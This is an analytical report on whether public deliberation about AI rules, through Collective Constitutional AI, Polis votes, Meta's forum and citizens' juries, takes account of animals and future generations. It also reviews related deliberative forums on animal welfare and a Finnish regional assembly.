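# Animals and Future Generations in Public Deliberation on AI Rules

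## How the public is asked about AI rules, and who cannot take part

Public deliberation on AI rules is the practice of asking ordinary citizens how AI systems should behave and how companies and governments should control them. It draws on older experiments in which governments chose citizens by lot to advise on subjects such as climate policy. Since 2023, AI developers, non-profits and the government of Taiwan have applied similar methods to chatbots and AI policy.

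The public's answers about AI rules can affect animals and people who do not exist yet. A model that follows these rules may advise a farmer on housing hens or a ministry on storing nuclear waste, but neither the hens nor the people who will live near the waste can join the discussion. This report calls animals, nature and future generations "absent parties" because decisions affect them but they cannot attend or vote. "Non-human interests" means whatever can go well or badly for animals and, as some authors use the term, for ecosystems.

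### Assemblies, platforms and constitutions

A mini-public is a small group of citizens that learns about an issue, discusses it and makes recommendations. The organiser usually picks its members by stratified lottery, a random draw with quotas that make the group resemble the wider population in age, sex, region and similar traits. A citizens' assembly is a larger mini-public, often of 40 to 150 people, that meets over several sessions. Its members read briefing material, question witnesses, talk in small groups with a facilitator and then vote or look for agreement.

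Much of the public consultation on AI has happened online instead, often on Polis, a platform where participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. Software sorts participants into opinion groups by how they voted. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) classes Polis as a "wiki-survey", in which respondents vote on items supplied by other respondents. Polis can include a thousand people cheaply, but a participant may vote on thirty-odd statements and leave without hearing a witness or answering an objection.

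The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research organisation, uses the term "alignment assembly" for a process that gathers public input and is meant to shape how developers build AI or how it behaves. Some of these processes end in a "collective constitution", a list of principles that organisers draw from the public input and developers use to train a model. The word "constitution" comes from Constitutional AI, a method in which developers write principles in ordinary language and then train a model further to follow them.

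### Who has asked

*Alignment Assemblies*, by the Collective Intelligence Project, covers five pilots from 2023. The organisation worked with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to ask the US public which risks of language models worried it most. It also worked with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to gather principles for a chatbot, an exercise that became Collective Constitutional AI. Taiwan's digital ministry sought views on copyright, bias and public services, and the Creative Commons foundation sought views on the use of openly licensed work in AI training. The fifth pilot polled participants in an international summit on democracy.

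AI laboratories have since run their own versions. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey in which about 1,000 people living in 19 countries ranked possible chatbot answers, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists this kind of exercise among the feedback mechanisms the company is investing in. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes how the company used an AI interviewer to talk with tens of thousands of Claude users in 159 countries. Each user spoke alone with the interviewer and did not have to weigh other people's reasons.

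Public consultations outside the companies range from a small panel to a proposed global assembly. Connected by Data (2024), a British non-profit, reported on the People's Panel on AI, in which 11 members of the public, picked by lottery, reviewed the fringe events around the UK's AI summit in late 2023. Taiwan's ministry later commissioned more alignment assemblies, which, according to Participedia's *When AI Meets Governance*, combined Polis data with live sessions for professionals and the public. A coalition of non-profits, the Citizens' Track on AI, was preparing a toolkit for community assemblies in September 2026. Davies, in the coalition's white paper, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, argues that international forums on AI have shut out much of the world and should commit to hearing the results of such assemblies. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*,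 an essay written with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, proposes a global citizens' assembly independent of AI laboratories and national governments.

These bodies can deliberate well and still have little power. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, set out a scale from level 0, where a company or government decides alone, to level 5, where a democratic system also decides when and how the public will have its say. At level 1, the public informs a decision, but the authority interprets the input as it wishes. At level 2, the result takes effect by default unless the authority vetoes it under criteria fixed beforehand, and from level 3 up, the result is binding. They tentatively place Collective Constitutional AI at level 1, along with the Community Forums that Meta has held on AI. A recommendation on animals from a process at that level would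 be only advisory.

### From a vote to a model's behaviour

Suppose someone believes a chatbot should consider animal suffering when it gives advice. If the public is asked about AI rules through roughly the process that Huang and colleagues followed, that opinion can be lost at almost every stage.

To take part, a person must first be in the sample. Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography, and screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI. Someone must then write an opinion down before anyone can vote on it. Participants could add a statement only after voting on at least 30 others, or on all of them if there were fewer.

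The researchers then moderated the 1,127 statements participants had contributed, keeping 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful material and anything irrelevant to the task. Irrelevant statements included requests that training could not satisfy, such as one that the AI should report illegal activity. The statement about animal suffering in advice would probably have stayed, but a demand that the developer keep its data centres away from wetlands would probably have been removed, since it concerns the company's conduct and no chatbot reply could fulfil it.

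The researchers chose among the remaining statements using group-aware consensus (GAC), a Polis score that multiplies together the estimated agreement rates of the opinion groups. Multiplying the rates prevents a large group from outweighing a small one, but it also means that one dissenting group can keep a statement out. There were two opinion groups, and the effective cut-off was 0.723. A statement with estimated agreement of 90 per cent in one group and 80 per cent in the other would score 0.72 and just miss. The researchers arrived at this cut-off by taking the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution, rather than by applying a theory of how much agreement is enough.

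The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that". They tried to change as little as possible, but merging can replace a specific interest with a general one. For example, if an editor merges "consider animal suffering" into "avoid causing harm", the resulting instruction no longer mentions animals.

In training, the model produces pairs of responses to a set of prompts, an automated judge picks the response in each pair that better fits a principle, and the model learns to favour the chosen responses. A principle about animals therefore has little effect if none of the prompts concerns them. Huang and colleagues used the same harmful prompts for the public constitution as for the company's, and acknowledged that a set tailored to the public's principles might have been better. They also left the model to resolve conflicts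 between principles case by case, so it might put an instruction about serving the user ahead of one to consider animals.

The researchers had no direct measure of adherence, so nobody could say exactly how far the finished model followed its constitution. The problem persists with Anthropic's current document. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says that this document directly shapes the model's behaviour, but that outputs may not always live up to it. The document states the developer's intentions, and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* calls it the final authority on the company's vision for the model. Ovadya and colleagues report that the public's list was used to train a research model, and that one of its clauses was used in training a deployed model.

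In OpenAI's process, participants ranked four candidate answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, explained their rankings, and scored and wrote criteria for a good answer, but they did not propose principles. Researchers and a reasoning model looked for places where the rankings departed from the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, and turned them into proposed amendments. Internal reviewers then adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final wording matched what they meant. This process can exclude an interest before participants rank any answers, because no prompt concerns it.

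### Why animals and future people are a special case

Many living people are also left out of these exercises. Huang and colleagues say that their sample was small and American, and OpenAI's participants all had to read English. Organisers can address such gaps in familiar ways, such as translation, payment, a wider lottery or a second exercise in another country. None of these would work for a hen or for someone who will be born in 2150, because organisers cannot recruit either.

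Animals and future people cannot correct false claims about themselves. If a briefing paper says that disabled users rarely need a certain feature, a disabled participant can object from experience. If it says that fish feel no pain, or that people a century from now will be rich enough to repair any damage, someone else has to know better and care enough to object. Animals and future people also cannot reject the result. Ovadya and colleagues count public acceptance and outside accountability among the conditions for trusting a democratic process. People alive today can vote against a recommendation, complain to a newspaper or stop using the product. Animals can do none of this, and future people may one day condemn a decision, but only after living with its effects.

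Animals and future people differ in how we can learn what they need. Animals exist now, so scientists can observe their health and behaviour, though the evidence is often hard to interpret. Nobody can observe future people, but it is fairly safe to assume that they will need food, health and security much as people do today, while the needs of an octopus are much less obvious to humans.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel raised both cases in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), before any of these exercises took place. He compares several things an AI system could align with: a user's instructions, intentions, preferences or interests, or moral values. If the system is to align with interests, he writes, someone must decide whose interests count. He asks whether to include people not yet born as well as those now alive, and "nonhuman animals and other forms of sentient life"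 as well as humans. He mentions the intrinsic value of the environment separately, as something an approach based on interests might miss.

Gabriel leaves these questions open, but he thinks it better to start from the idea that future people matter in their own right. He argues that aligning AI with the preferences of people alive today would protect future generations only as far as people today care about them, and that this concern is likely to weaken for more distant generations.

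Gabriel argues that because people disagree about morality, the task is to find a fair way of choosing principles, and that an ideal process would include the reasoned opinions of everyone willing to cooperate. Animals and people not yet born have no reasoned opinions to include, so a process could meet this standard and still ignore them. Gabriel also warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, because earlier societies accepted serious injustices without noticing them. Faithfully recording what the public thinks today would satisfy the demand for inclusion but would not guard against injustices the public fails to notice.

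In practice, the interests of those who cannot take part enter a public process only when a person raises them, and they then count as that person's opinion. Whether anyone raises them depends partly on the participants and partly on what the organiser has arranged.

### The organiser's choices

An organiser meets the relevant choices in roughly this order.

1. The remit is the question and limits that the organiser gives a deliberating body. A remit confined to what users want from a chatbot can put animals out of scope before anyone has arrived.
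2. Questions, prompts and seed statements come next. A seed statement is one that the organiser places on a voting platform before participants arrive, as an example and a first item to vote on.
3. Briefing materials and witnesses determine which facts participants share, and whether anyone with knowledge of animal welfare or long-term risk is there to answer questions.
4. The organiser may give absent parties a seat through a spokesperson, a human assigned to speak for an animal, a species, an ecosystem or future people. Someone then has to decide who appoints this person and whether the seat carries a vote.
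5. Exercises can ask participants to imagine another position. The best known is the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing which position they will occupy.
6. Counting and translation into rules settle how much agreement a proposal needs, who edits it, and what the developer or government does with the text.

One worry about nearly all public consultations on AI rules is that a process that never mentions absent parties excludes them by default. None of the core questions in the five pilots of 2023 names animals or future people. The question put to the public for Anthropic asked which behavioural principles AI should follow. Participants could raise either group, but they had to think of it themselves during an exercise about chatbots. An organiser who then finds few statements on the subject cannot easily tell whether people were indifferent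 or had not thought of it.

The other worry is that mentioning animals or future generations may influence participants' answers. Someone who has never connected animals with AI may take a seed statement or an invited witness as a hint about the answer the organiser wants, and go along with it. The serious version of this worry is steering, where the organiser designs a process to favour their preferred conclusion while making it appear open.

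The exercises provide little evidence on either point. Huang and colleagues thought their 21 seed statements were unlikely to have made a material difference, because 275 statements were eventually in circulation and mainly the first few voters would have seen the seeds. That inference is reasonable, but they did not compare the result with one from a different set of seeds. OpenAI conceded that the prompts it selected shaped the feedback it received, which applies whether or not the prompts include animals.

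## What AI exercises have recorded about animals and future generations

Animals and future generations hardly appear in the published results of public exercises on AI. Five exercises with results published between 2023 and 2026 asked people about rules for chatbots, the risks of AI, how to share scarce electricity and AI's place in daily life. None of their principles, proposals or headline findings mentions animals or people not yet born, but the reason is harder to establish.

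### The public's rules for a chatbot

Collective Constitutional AI left the most complete record of the five, because Huang and colleagues printed the statements they started with, many of those they merged, and the final list of principles. They invited participants to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" and explained that they wanted the chatbot to behave in line with the public's values. The 1,002 participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The published average of 34 fits the number of votes per statement better than the number per person.)

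The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements alone, using criteria it had agreed on with Anthropic beforehand. Moderation left 275 statements, and the average participant voted on at most about one in seven. A statement about animals could have been on the platform without most participants seeing it.

The researchers had written 21 seed statements because participants in pilots without seeds were confused and proposed rules outside the task's scope. Seven seeds came from Anthropic's existing constitution. To keep the set varied, the researchers labelled each candidate by whether it promoted good behaviour or discouraged bad behaviour, and whether it concerned rights, language models in particular, existential risk or a controversial subject. They had no label for who or what a statement would protect. The seeds mention users, humanity, marginalised communities and non-Western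 perspectives, but not animals, nature, the environment or future generations.

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* sets out the final list of 75 public principles beside the company's 58. Thirteen of the public principles contain "human", "humans" or "humanity", but this list also has none that names animals, nature, the environment or future generations. The selection did keep some unconventional ideas, such as preferring the response with "the least jealousy towards humans" or the one that is "least scary".

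The principle most likely to restrain cruelty to animals is to choose the response that "least endorses torture, slavery, or cruelty". It is almost identical to a seed statement, an example that researchers wrote for participants and based on Anthropic's list of principles. Anthropic had drawn on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and its version of the principle carries the numbers 4 and 5, which match the Declaration's articles on slavery and torture. Participants approved the principle, but its wording came from a document about humans, and their votes do not show whether they had animals in mind.

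Some of the other principles could cover animals if read generously. One is to choose the response least likely to "cause harm to the user or anyone else". Others are against violent behaviour and in favour of obeying the law, which in the United States includes laws against animal cruelty. Whether "anyone else" includes animals depends on how the automated judge applies the phrase during training.

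Merging statements sometimes broadened the wording. The researchers combined "The ai should not hurt humans" with a statement about users harming themselves or others, and the result kept "others" but dropped "humans". The merged rule can be applied to animals but does not require this.

One of the public's principles gives future people some indirect protection. It is to prefer the response less likely to "threaten humanity or act to eradicate humanity", and it too builds on a seed from the company's list. Preventing extinction matters for future generations because they could not exist otherwise, but the principle has much less bearing on harms that humanity would survive, such as pumping an aquifer dry or leaving a large public debt. The company's list goes a little further by including a principle of preferring the response that is less risky for humanity "in the long run", which has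 no equivalent in the public's list.

### Why the missing principles are hard to interpret

The seeds and the final principles do not show whether participants cared about animals, because they leave out most of what happened in between. Someone may have proposed a rule about animals that moderators removed or that one of the opinion groups rejected. Huang and colleagues put the anonymised statements and votes on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data, so anyone can search them for such a rule.

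In the same record, participants raised the needs of a vulnerable group that no seed statement mentioned. In three statements, they asked for the AI to be accessible to people with disabilities or understanding towards them, and the researchers later merged these into a principle. Unlike animals, however, disabled people and their relatives could take part, and some may have been in the sample.

The seeds may also have influenced the result more than the researchers thought. At least nine of the 21 closely match rules in the final list, including those on helpfulness, aggression, human equality and cruelty. Participants might have written similar rules without the seeds, so the matches do not prove that the seeds caused the result. But they show that a seed could pass through the whole process nearly unchanged, and a seed about animals would have had the same chance.

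Three statements that asked participants to rank one interest above another failed to win both opinion groups. One said that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. Democracy Technologies, a publication on digital participation, reports that 56 per cent of participants agreed with it and 25 per cent disagreed, but the two groups divided over it and it did not enter the constitution. The other two were seed statements, one placing the common good above individual rights and the other placing individual liberty above collective welfare. The successful statements about disability asked for consideration without ranking one interest above another. A rule against cruelty to animals might therefore attract broader support than a rule to put animals first, but Collective Constitutional AI did not test either kind of rule with wording that named animals.

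### How the trained model answered questions about dogs and rivers

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's list and another on the company's list. They kept everything else the same, including the earlier training data and the number of training steps. Two of the researchers then read both lists and wrote prompts they thought would bring out differences between the models.

One prompt was about whether dogfights to the death should be banned. The model trained on the public's principles answered that they should, because dogfighting is cruel and causes immense suffering. It added that "all dogs deserve to live freely without fear of violence." The comparison model replied that it did not feel comfortable giving advice about dogfighting or animal cruelty.

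The public's principle against cruelty cannot explain this difference by itself, because the company's list also opposes cruelty. Huang and colleagues describe a more general pattern in which the model trained on the public's list tended to argue against harmful acts, while the comparison model tended to avoid the subject. They saw the same contrast when they asked about legalising murder and about letting companies dump toxic waste into rivers. Both models had been trained on the same text before either constitution was introduced, and presumably both had learned from it that people regard dogfighting as cruel. The public's list seems to have made the model more likely to express a judgement that it could already produce.

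This result is mildly encouraging for people interested in animals. A general willingness to speak against harm was enough for the model to condemn cruelty to animals, even though the list never mentions them. But the test was easy, since dogfighting is illegal throughout the United States and few users would defend it. A harder test would be a farmer asking how many chickens will fit in a shed, where the farmer's income depends on giving the birds less space and the practice may be lawful. None of the published examples concerns farming or animal experiments. The researchers also chose the dogfighting answers to illustrate how the models differed, so those answers do not show how often either model would respond that way.

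The formal evaluations were not designed to detect whether the public's list had changed how the model treated animals or future generations. The researchers tested general knowledge, school mathematics, political opinions and social bias, and asked human raters to compare the models' replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. The bias test covered nine characteristics of people, such as age, nationality and religion.

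The model trained on the public's list showed less bias than the comparison model on all nine characteristics, with a comparatively large drop for disability. Huang and colleagues suggest that the principle about disability may be the reason. If so, a principle that named animals might also have had a measurable effect. But in their earlier account of the project, they report that bias over physical appearance also fell markedly, even though no principle in the public's list names physical appearance. Something other than naming a group must therefore have contributed to at least some of the improvement.

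### Questions about risks, users and households

The Collective Intelligence Project ran a related exercise with OpenAI in June 2023. Its *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes how 1,000 US adults completed and ranked sentences about what they wanted to ensure when making AI "safe for the public". Participants used the platform AllOurIdeas to choose the better of two statements at a time, and the organisers scored each statement by how often it won.

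The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements in the voting pool, and participants wrote the other 44. The organisers later sorted them all into 15 categories of concern. Misuse, legality, wellbeing and the effects of AI on thinking each had a category, but animals and future people did not. Ten statements fell under "Advanced AI", which covers fears such as AI agents taking over. Like the rule against eradicating humanity, those fears are relevant to future people but do not mention them.

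Participants could change the agenda here, and they wrote all five of the highest-scoring statements. These dealt with understanding AI, regulating it, checking facts and blocking hateful or violent content, helping people, and preventing subversive uses. The organisers' seed statements are therefore less likely to be the only reason animals received so little attention. But the opening words focused participants on the safety of the public, and few people would take "the public" to include animals.

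Participants in Meta's exercise had more time to discuss the issues but less choice of subject. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a weekend of online deliberation in October 2023 with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants received briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal, talked in small groups and questioned panels of experts. They completed a survey before and after the event, as did a control group of 1,108 people who did not deliberate.

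Meta's central question was which principles should guide how generative AI engages with users. The proposals fell under 12 questions, including whether a chatbot should remember past conversations, behave like a human, risk giving offence or take part in a romance. None of the proposals mentions animals, nature or future people. Participants could raise these subjects in a small group, but the survey measured opinions on the organisers' proposals, so the ratings would not have included any new concern.

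Some results suggest that participants would consider people outside the conversation when a proposal mentioned them. After deliberating, 30 to 44 per cent of participants, depending on the country, supported letting chatbots draw perspectives from a user's national organisations regardless of how those organisations treated marginalised groups. Support was higher, at 61 to 70 per cent, for a version excluding perspectives that marginalise some groups or conflict with human rights.

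Chang and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked about using a chatbot to help with a relationship. Between 18 and 29 per cent supported this if the other person did not know, compared with 52 to 62 per cent if the other person did. In both comparisons, answers changed when the wording drew attention to people other than the chatbot's user. Researchers could reasonably try the same approach with animals, although respondents' concern for a deceived partner may not extend to fish.

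*Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a citizen jury that asked Brussels residents how a hypothetical AI system should distribute electricity during a brownout, when supply falls short of demand. The organisers selected 20 people, of whom 14 attended the first eight-hour session and nine remained at the end of the third.

The jurors ranked types of household and the values that should guide the system. They ended with seven guiding principles, which included meeting everyone's primary needs, redistributing electricity in favour of disadvantaged people, protecting privacy and letting users object. None of the seven mentions animals, nature or future people. Some of these omissions were likely because the jurors were ranking households. For example, a power cut can stop the ventilation in a livestock barn, but a ranking of households would not include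 the barn.

The jurors also wrote utopian or dystopian stories about life with the system and illustrated them with an image generator. The organisers gave them questions to answer in the story, such as when and where it took place and who was there. This made the jurors think about the future, but they could do so by imagining their own lives or those of their neighbours. In an exercise about future generations, the organisers would have to ask how a decision would affect people born after it was made.

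The organisers also told facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should distribute the electricity at all, because the jury belonged to a research project about AI. One juror complained afterwards that there had been "no debate about if AI is necessary". Pop Stefanija and Heyman accept the criticism and warn that such limits can turn participation into approval of a decision already made. The instruction discouraged jurors from comparing the AI system with simpler ways of saving or sharing power, which might have had different effects on the environment.

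The largest of the five exercises, seven rounds of the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, reached more than 6,000 people in 70 countries during 2025. The headline findings in its summary, *How the World Lives with AI*, cover trust, emotional support, companionship, children and jobs, but not animals or future generations. The organisation has also held a Global Dialogue on AI and animal communication. The only possible non-human minds in the summary are AI systems, which one in three participants thought might be conscious.

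Respondents gave strongly protective answers to questions about children. The Collective Intelligence Project found that 87.4 per cent feared that children would become emotionally dependent on AI, and 73.1 per cent supported actively discouraging attachment. These answers show some concern for the future, because children will live with the consequences of today's rules for longer than most adults. But they are about people who are already alive, whom parents know and can speak for.

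The table sets the five exercises side by side. "Absent parties" again means animals, nature and future generations.

| Exercise | Source | Material given to participants | What participants contributed | Published output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Huang and colleagues | 21 seed statements, none naming absent parties | 1,127 statements; those behind the final principles name people with disabilities but no absent parties | 75 principles, none naming absent parties; one opposes cruelty and one opposes eradicating humanity |
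| Risk exercise with OpenAI | Collective Intelligence Project | 92 seed statements about the risks of AI and how to manage them | 44 statements, including the five highest-scoring, none of which names absent parties | 15 categories of concern; the environment is part of one, and none is for animals or future people |
| Meta Community Forum | Chang and colleagues | Proposals under 12 questions about chatbots and users, none naming absent parties | Discussion in small groups, questions to experts and survey answers | Ratings of the organisers' proposals |
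| Brussels citizen jury | Pop Stefanija and Heyman | A scenario about distributing electricity during a brownout | Rankings of households and values, and stories about the future | Seven guiding principles, none naming absent parties |
| Global Dialogues 2025 | Collective Intelligence Project | Topical questions that changed from round to round | Answers from more than 6,000 people | Headline findings on use, trust and perceptions, none about absent parties |

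None of the five exercises combined an open agenda with long discussion. The two that let people add statements relied on quick online votes. Democracy Technologies notes that these two also fell short of the usual standards for citizens' assemblies, because they took place only online, included only Americans and had an uncertain effect on the companies. The Meta forum and the Brussels jury gave people time to learn and argue, but the discussions were about users and households. The results therefore provide little evidence of what an informed group would recommend if asked directly how AI should treat animals or future people.

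### When "the environment" does not mean animals

Concern about the environment is easy to mistake for concern about animals. AI data centres use electricity and often water, and a participant who objects to one drawing water from a river may be worried about household bills, the river's fish, or whether there will be enough to drink in fifty years. If a report groups all of these under "environment", readers cannot tell how much support there is for animals or for future people.

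In its risk exercise with OpenAI, for example, the Collective Intelligence Project placed environmental effects in a category called "Social & Economic", together with jobs, economic growth, inequality, democracy and the question of who profits. The category holds 21 statements, so its average score does not isolate environmental effects. Another category is called "Ecosystem", but it covers monopolies, arms races and open-source software within the AI industry.

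The answer about toxic waste in the Collective Constitutional AI project raises a similar problem. The model trained on the public's principles gave harm to the environment and to people's health as reasons against dumping. The answer leaves open whether the environment matters for its own sake, for the animals living in the river, or for people who will use the water later. The answer about dogfighting was much clearer because it referred to the dogs' suffering.

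The distinction matters because these interests can conflict. Keeping hens indoors at high density can reduce the land and feed needed for each egg while making the hens' lives worse. Killing deer can protect a young forest that people will enjoy a century from now. A chatbot following a rule to "protect the environment" might support both practices, while one following a rule to "avoid animal suffering" might oppose them.

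An organiser can avoid much of this confusion by recording the reason for a concern as well as its subject. If a participant objects to AI's water use, a facilitator can ask who or what it would harm. The analyst can then count effects on people alive now, future people, individual animals and ecosystems separately, and count one statement under several headings where needed. On a voting platform with no facilitator, the organiser would need a separate statement for each of these concerns, because nobody can tell from a vote for "AI should not harm the environment" why the participant agreed.

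## Whether deliberation alone widens participants' concern

Each of the AI exercises described so far gave people either an open agenda or enough time to argue, but not both. An organiser might hope that people given both would consider animals and future generations without being prompted. The organiser could then leave these topics off the agenda and avoid any suspicion of steering. Several political theorists have argued that discussion widens people's concern in roughly this way. Researchers have tested parts of this claim, often in citizens' juries, which are mini-publics of about ten to thirty people.

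### Why discussion might help

The main argument that deliberation widens concern is that participants have to give reasons others can accept. O'Neill (2005), in course notes for Lancaster University, links this to Kant's view that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle could not survive being made public. A householder can privately support a cheap way of storing nuclear waste because it lowers the electricity bill. If a juror gives the same reason aloud, someone will probably ask about the people who will live near the waste. Reasons that appeal to wider interests, including those of future generations and non-humans, should therefore do better in public discussion than in a market, where nobody has to explain a purchase.

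The argument that giving reasons in public widens people's concern is weaker for animals than for future people. Having to give reasons discourages selfish claims, but an unselfish claim can still leave animals out. A juror who defends crowded henhouses because poor families need cheap eggs is thinking of others, and everyone in the room may accept the reason. Future people are harder to leave out this way because most participants already believe that one generation owes something to the next.

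The political theorist Robert Goodin puts more weight on private reflection. His *Reflective Democracy* (2003) starts from the problem that millions of citizens cannot all talk to one another. He proposes "democratic deliberation within", in which each person weighs the reasons for and against a course of action and imagines being in the place of others. Ralston's *Dewey and Goodin on the Value of Monological Deliberation* (2010) explains that Goodin wants this to complement group discussion and thinks people can keep several perspectives in mind at once. Since people can imagine someone who is not in the room, the method could in principle include animals and people not yet born. Goodin considers it impractical to give nature a vote, and O'Neill quotes his view that the best hope is for enough influential people to "internalize" nature's interests.

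The method only works if people choose to imagine an absent party and do it reasonably well. *Perspective-Taking, Deliberation and Future Generations* (MacKenzie, Setälä and Kyllönen, 2025) points out that people often see future generations as an outgroup, and tend to disregard or misrepresent outgroups' perspectives. *For the Sake of the Future* (Kulha, Leino and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which deliberation alone made people more callous. In *The Role of Moral Imagination in Deliberation*, Dryzek and Tanasoca (2021) also doubt that talk is enough, and recommend adding images and experiences to help participants take in the interests of future generations, animals and ecosystems.

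### Learning more and caring more

If people favour more protection for animals after a deliberation, they may have learned new facts or come to care more about animals. Someone who has always thought that a hen's suffering matters may learn how little space hens have, and then support a ban on cages. This is an information effect, because the person's values haven't changed. Someone else may have known about the cages all along but come to believe that the suffering matters more, which is a change in values. A survey question about cages can't distinguish the two effects, because both people would give the same answer.

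The difference between learning about animals and coming to care more about them matters to an organiser because learning depends on somebody supplying the information. A juror who has learned about hens knows no more about fish than before, and may have no reason to think about animals at all when the subject changes to chatbots, whereas one who has come to care more about animals in general is more likely to raise them unprompted. Researchers can tell the two effects apart by comparing people who discuss an issue with people who only read about it, or by giving everyone the same facts and seeing whether they weigh them differently after discussing them.

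### Forums on animal protection

In *Deliberative Democracy in Action*, the political theorist Robert Garner (2018) examines five sets of forums in which people deliberated directly about animals. He finds some movement in opinion, mostly towards greater protection. He concludes that information caused all the documented shifts, that there was no evidence that values changed, and that people already committed to one side were less likely to change their views.

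The strongest signs of widening concern came from Welfare Quality, an EU-funded project. It set up juries of 10 to 12 people in Italy, Norway and the United Kingdom, which met weekly for two hours to comment on a scheme for scoring animal welfare on farms and at slaughter plants. Nearly all the jurors said they had not known the extent of intensive farming, and they were shocked by the crowding of broiler chickens, the birds' short lives and the number of lame dairy cows. One Norwegian juror covered her eyes while the jury watched video clips of farming practices.

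The jurors wanted stricter standards than the scientists who had drafted the scheme. They objected to letting a high score in one area compensate for a very low score in another, and most wanted to reserve the rating "excellent" for farms where animals could go outdoors. But many had already stressed space and natural behaviour in an opening exercise about what makes a good life for a farm animal. Learning about farms seems to have strengthened a view they already held.

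The juries also heard experts present a more radical position, animal rights, alongside an animal welfare perspective and one that treats animals mainly as means to human ends. At most two members of each jury showed any sympathy for animal rights, and the others generally responded to them with indifference or even hostility. The jurors did not come to believe that people should stop using animals for food.

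A British exercise on animal research shows how closely opinions can follow the material organisers provide. Understanding Animal Research, a group that promotes the use of animals in science, commissioned the polling company Ipsos MORI to hold workshops in Manchester, London and Cardiff in 2013. In the first round, participants heard facts and arguments on both sides and became more favourable to animal research. In the second, they watched undercover footage of misconduct in laboratories, supplied by the British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection, which campaigns against animal experiments. They became angry, many went back to opposing the research, and putting cameras in laboratories gained much support.

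If the workshops had ended after the first round, the organisers could have reported that deliberation made people more comfortable with animal research, but after the second round they could have reported nearly the opposite. Participants may have been judging laboratories by the latest evidence they had seen, without changing how much they cared about animals.

The other citizen forums Garner discusses dealt with xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs into people. Canada, the Netherlands and Switzerland each consulted citizens about it, as did a team of researchers in Britain. The Canadian and Dutch participants recommended a moratorium, while most of the Swiss panel preferred regulation. In Britain, xenotransplantation ranked last among nine ways of dealing with the kidney shortage. Opposition hardened in Canada and Britain as participants learned more.

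Animal welfare was never the participants' most important reason for those recommendations, though they look favourable to animals. Participants tended to worry most about public health, especially an infection that nobody could control. An organiser who counted only the recommendations could easily mistake fear of disease for concern about the animals. The same people might not oppose a use of animals that carried no danger to humans.

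The fifth forum, the Boyd Group, brought together British scientists, industry representatives and animal protection groups from the early 1990s. Its members agreed to oppose testing cosmetics and household products on animals, and some came to respect opponents they had dismissed. They made much less progress on whether medical research should use animals at all. The philosopher Stephen Clark, a regular participant, told Garner, "I'm not sure that anyone ever moved from their root convictions."

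Garner sets a high standard for what counts as a change in values. On animal experiments, a participant would have to decide that using animals is wrong however small the suffering and however large the benefit. Someone who came to give an animal's pain twice as much weight but still accepted some experiments would not meet this standard. The forums may therefore have produced smaller changes in values that the review did not count.

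The evidence for Garner's claim about information is also less firm than it sounds. Most of the organisers wanted to find out what people thought, not to measure how far their views moved, and Garner admits that nobody knows for sure whether views changed in the xenotransplantation cases. He also accepts that the effects of discussion and information are hard to separate when participants receive both. The changes he describes took place during the forums, so they do not show whether participants still held their new views months later.

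### A regional plan for 2050

Kulha and colleagues measured concern for future people more carefully in a Finnish experiment with a citizens' assembly that advised the Satakunta region on its strategy for 2050. The organisers wrote to 6,000 residents, of whom 281 volunteered. After the pandemic forced the event online, 55 took part in autumn 2020. They completed a survey, received a document about the region's economy, population and environment, and then joined a four-hour session in small groups.

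Before and after the session, participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (planning the region primarily from the perspective of its current inhabitants) to 10 (planning primarily from the perspective of its future ones). The average rose from 5.74 to 6.55, and statistical tests suggest that chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise. Participants also became slightly more willing to accept a lower standard of living or higher taxes for the sake of future generations, though the researchers could detect this change only when they combined all the groups.

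Five of the ten groups began with an exercise in imagining life in 2050, and the other five went straight into ordinary discussion. The average score on the planning scale rose in both sets of groups, so the exercise cannot be the whole explanation. But nobody was assigned to skip the discussion, so the effect of talking cannot be separated from that of reading the document or answering questions about future generations a week earlier. The final survey came right after the session, so it could not show whether the change lasted.

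Kulha and colleagues also asked about floods, a recurring danger in the region. Participants chose among three policies that would each prevent 30 destructive floods in total. The first would prevent 20 during their own generation and 10 during the next, the second 10 and then 20, and the third none and then all 30. The researchers left out an equal split because most people tend to choose it.

The flood question tests values better than the planning scale because it specifies how many floods a policy would prevent, so participants only had to decide which generation should benefit. Their answers did not change significantly, and support for protecting the next generation fell slightly in the ordinary discussion groups. An experiment with 55 people could easily miss a modest effect, but this one gives no sign that discussion made participants more generous when the two generations' interests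 conflicted.

The assembly's priorities also suggest that thinking about the future need not lead to concern for nature. Participants each picked three goals from a list that included biodiversity and climate change. After deliberating, they most often picked economic development and jobs, education, and transport. These goals could benefit future inhabitants too, so the choices are consistent with the higher score on the planning scale.

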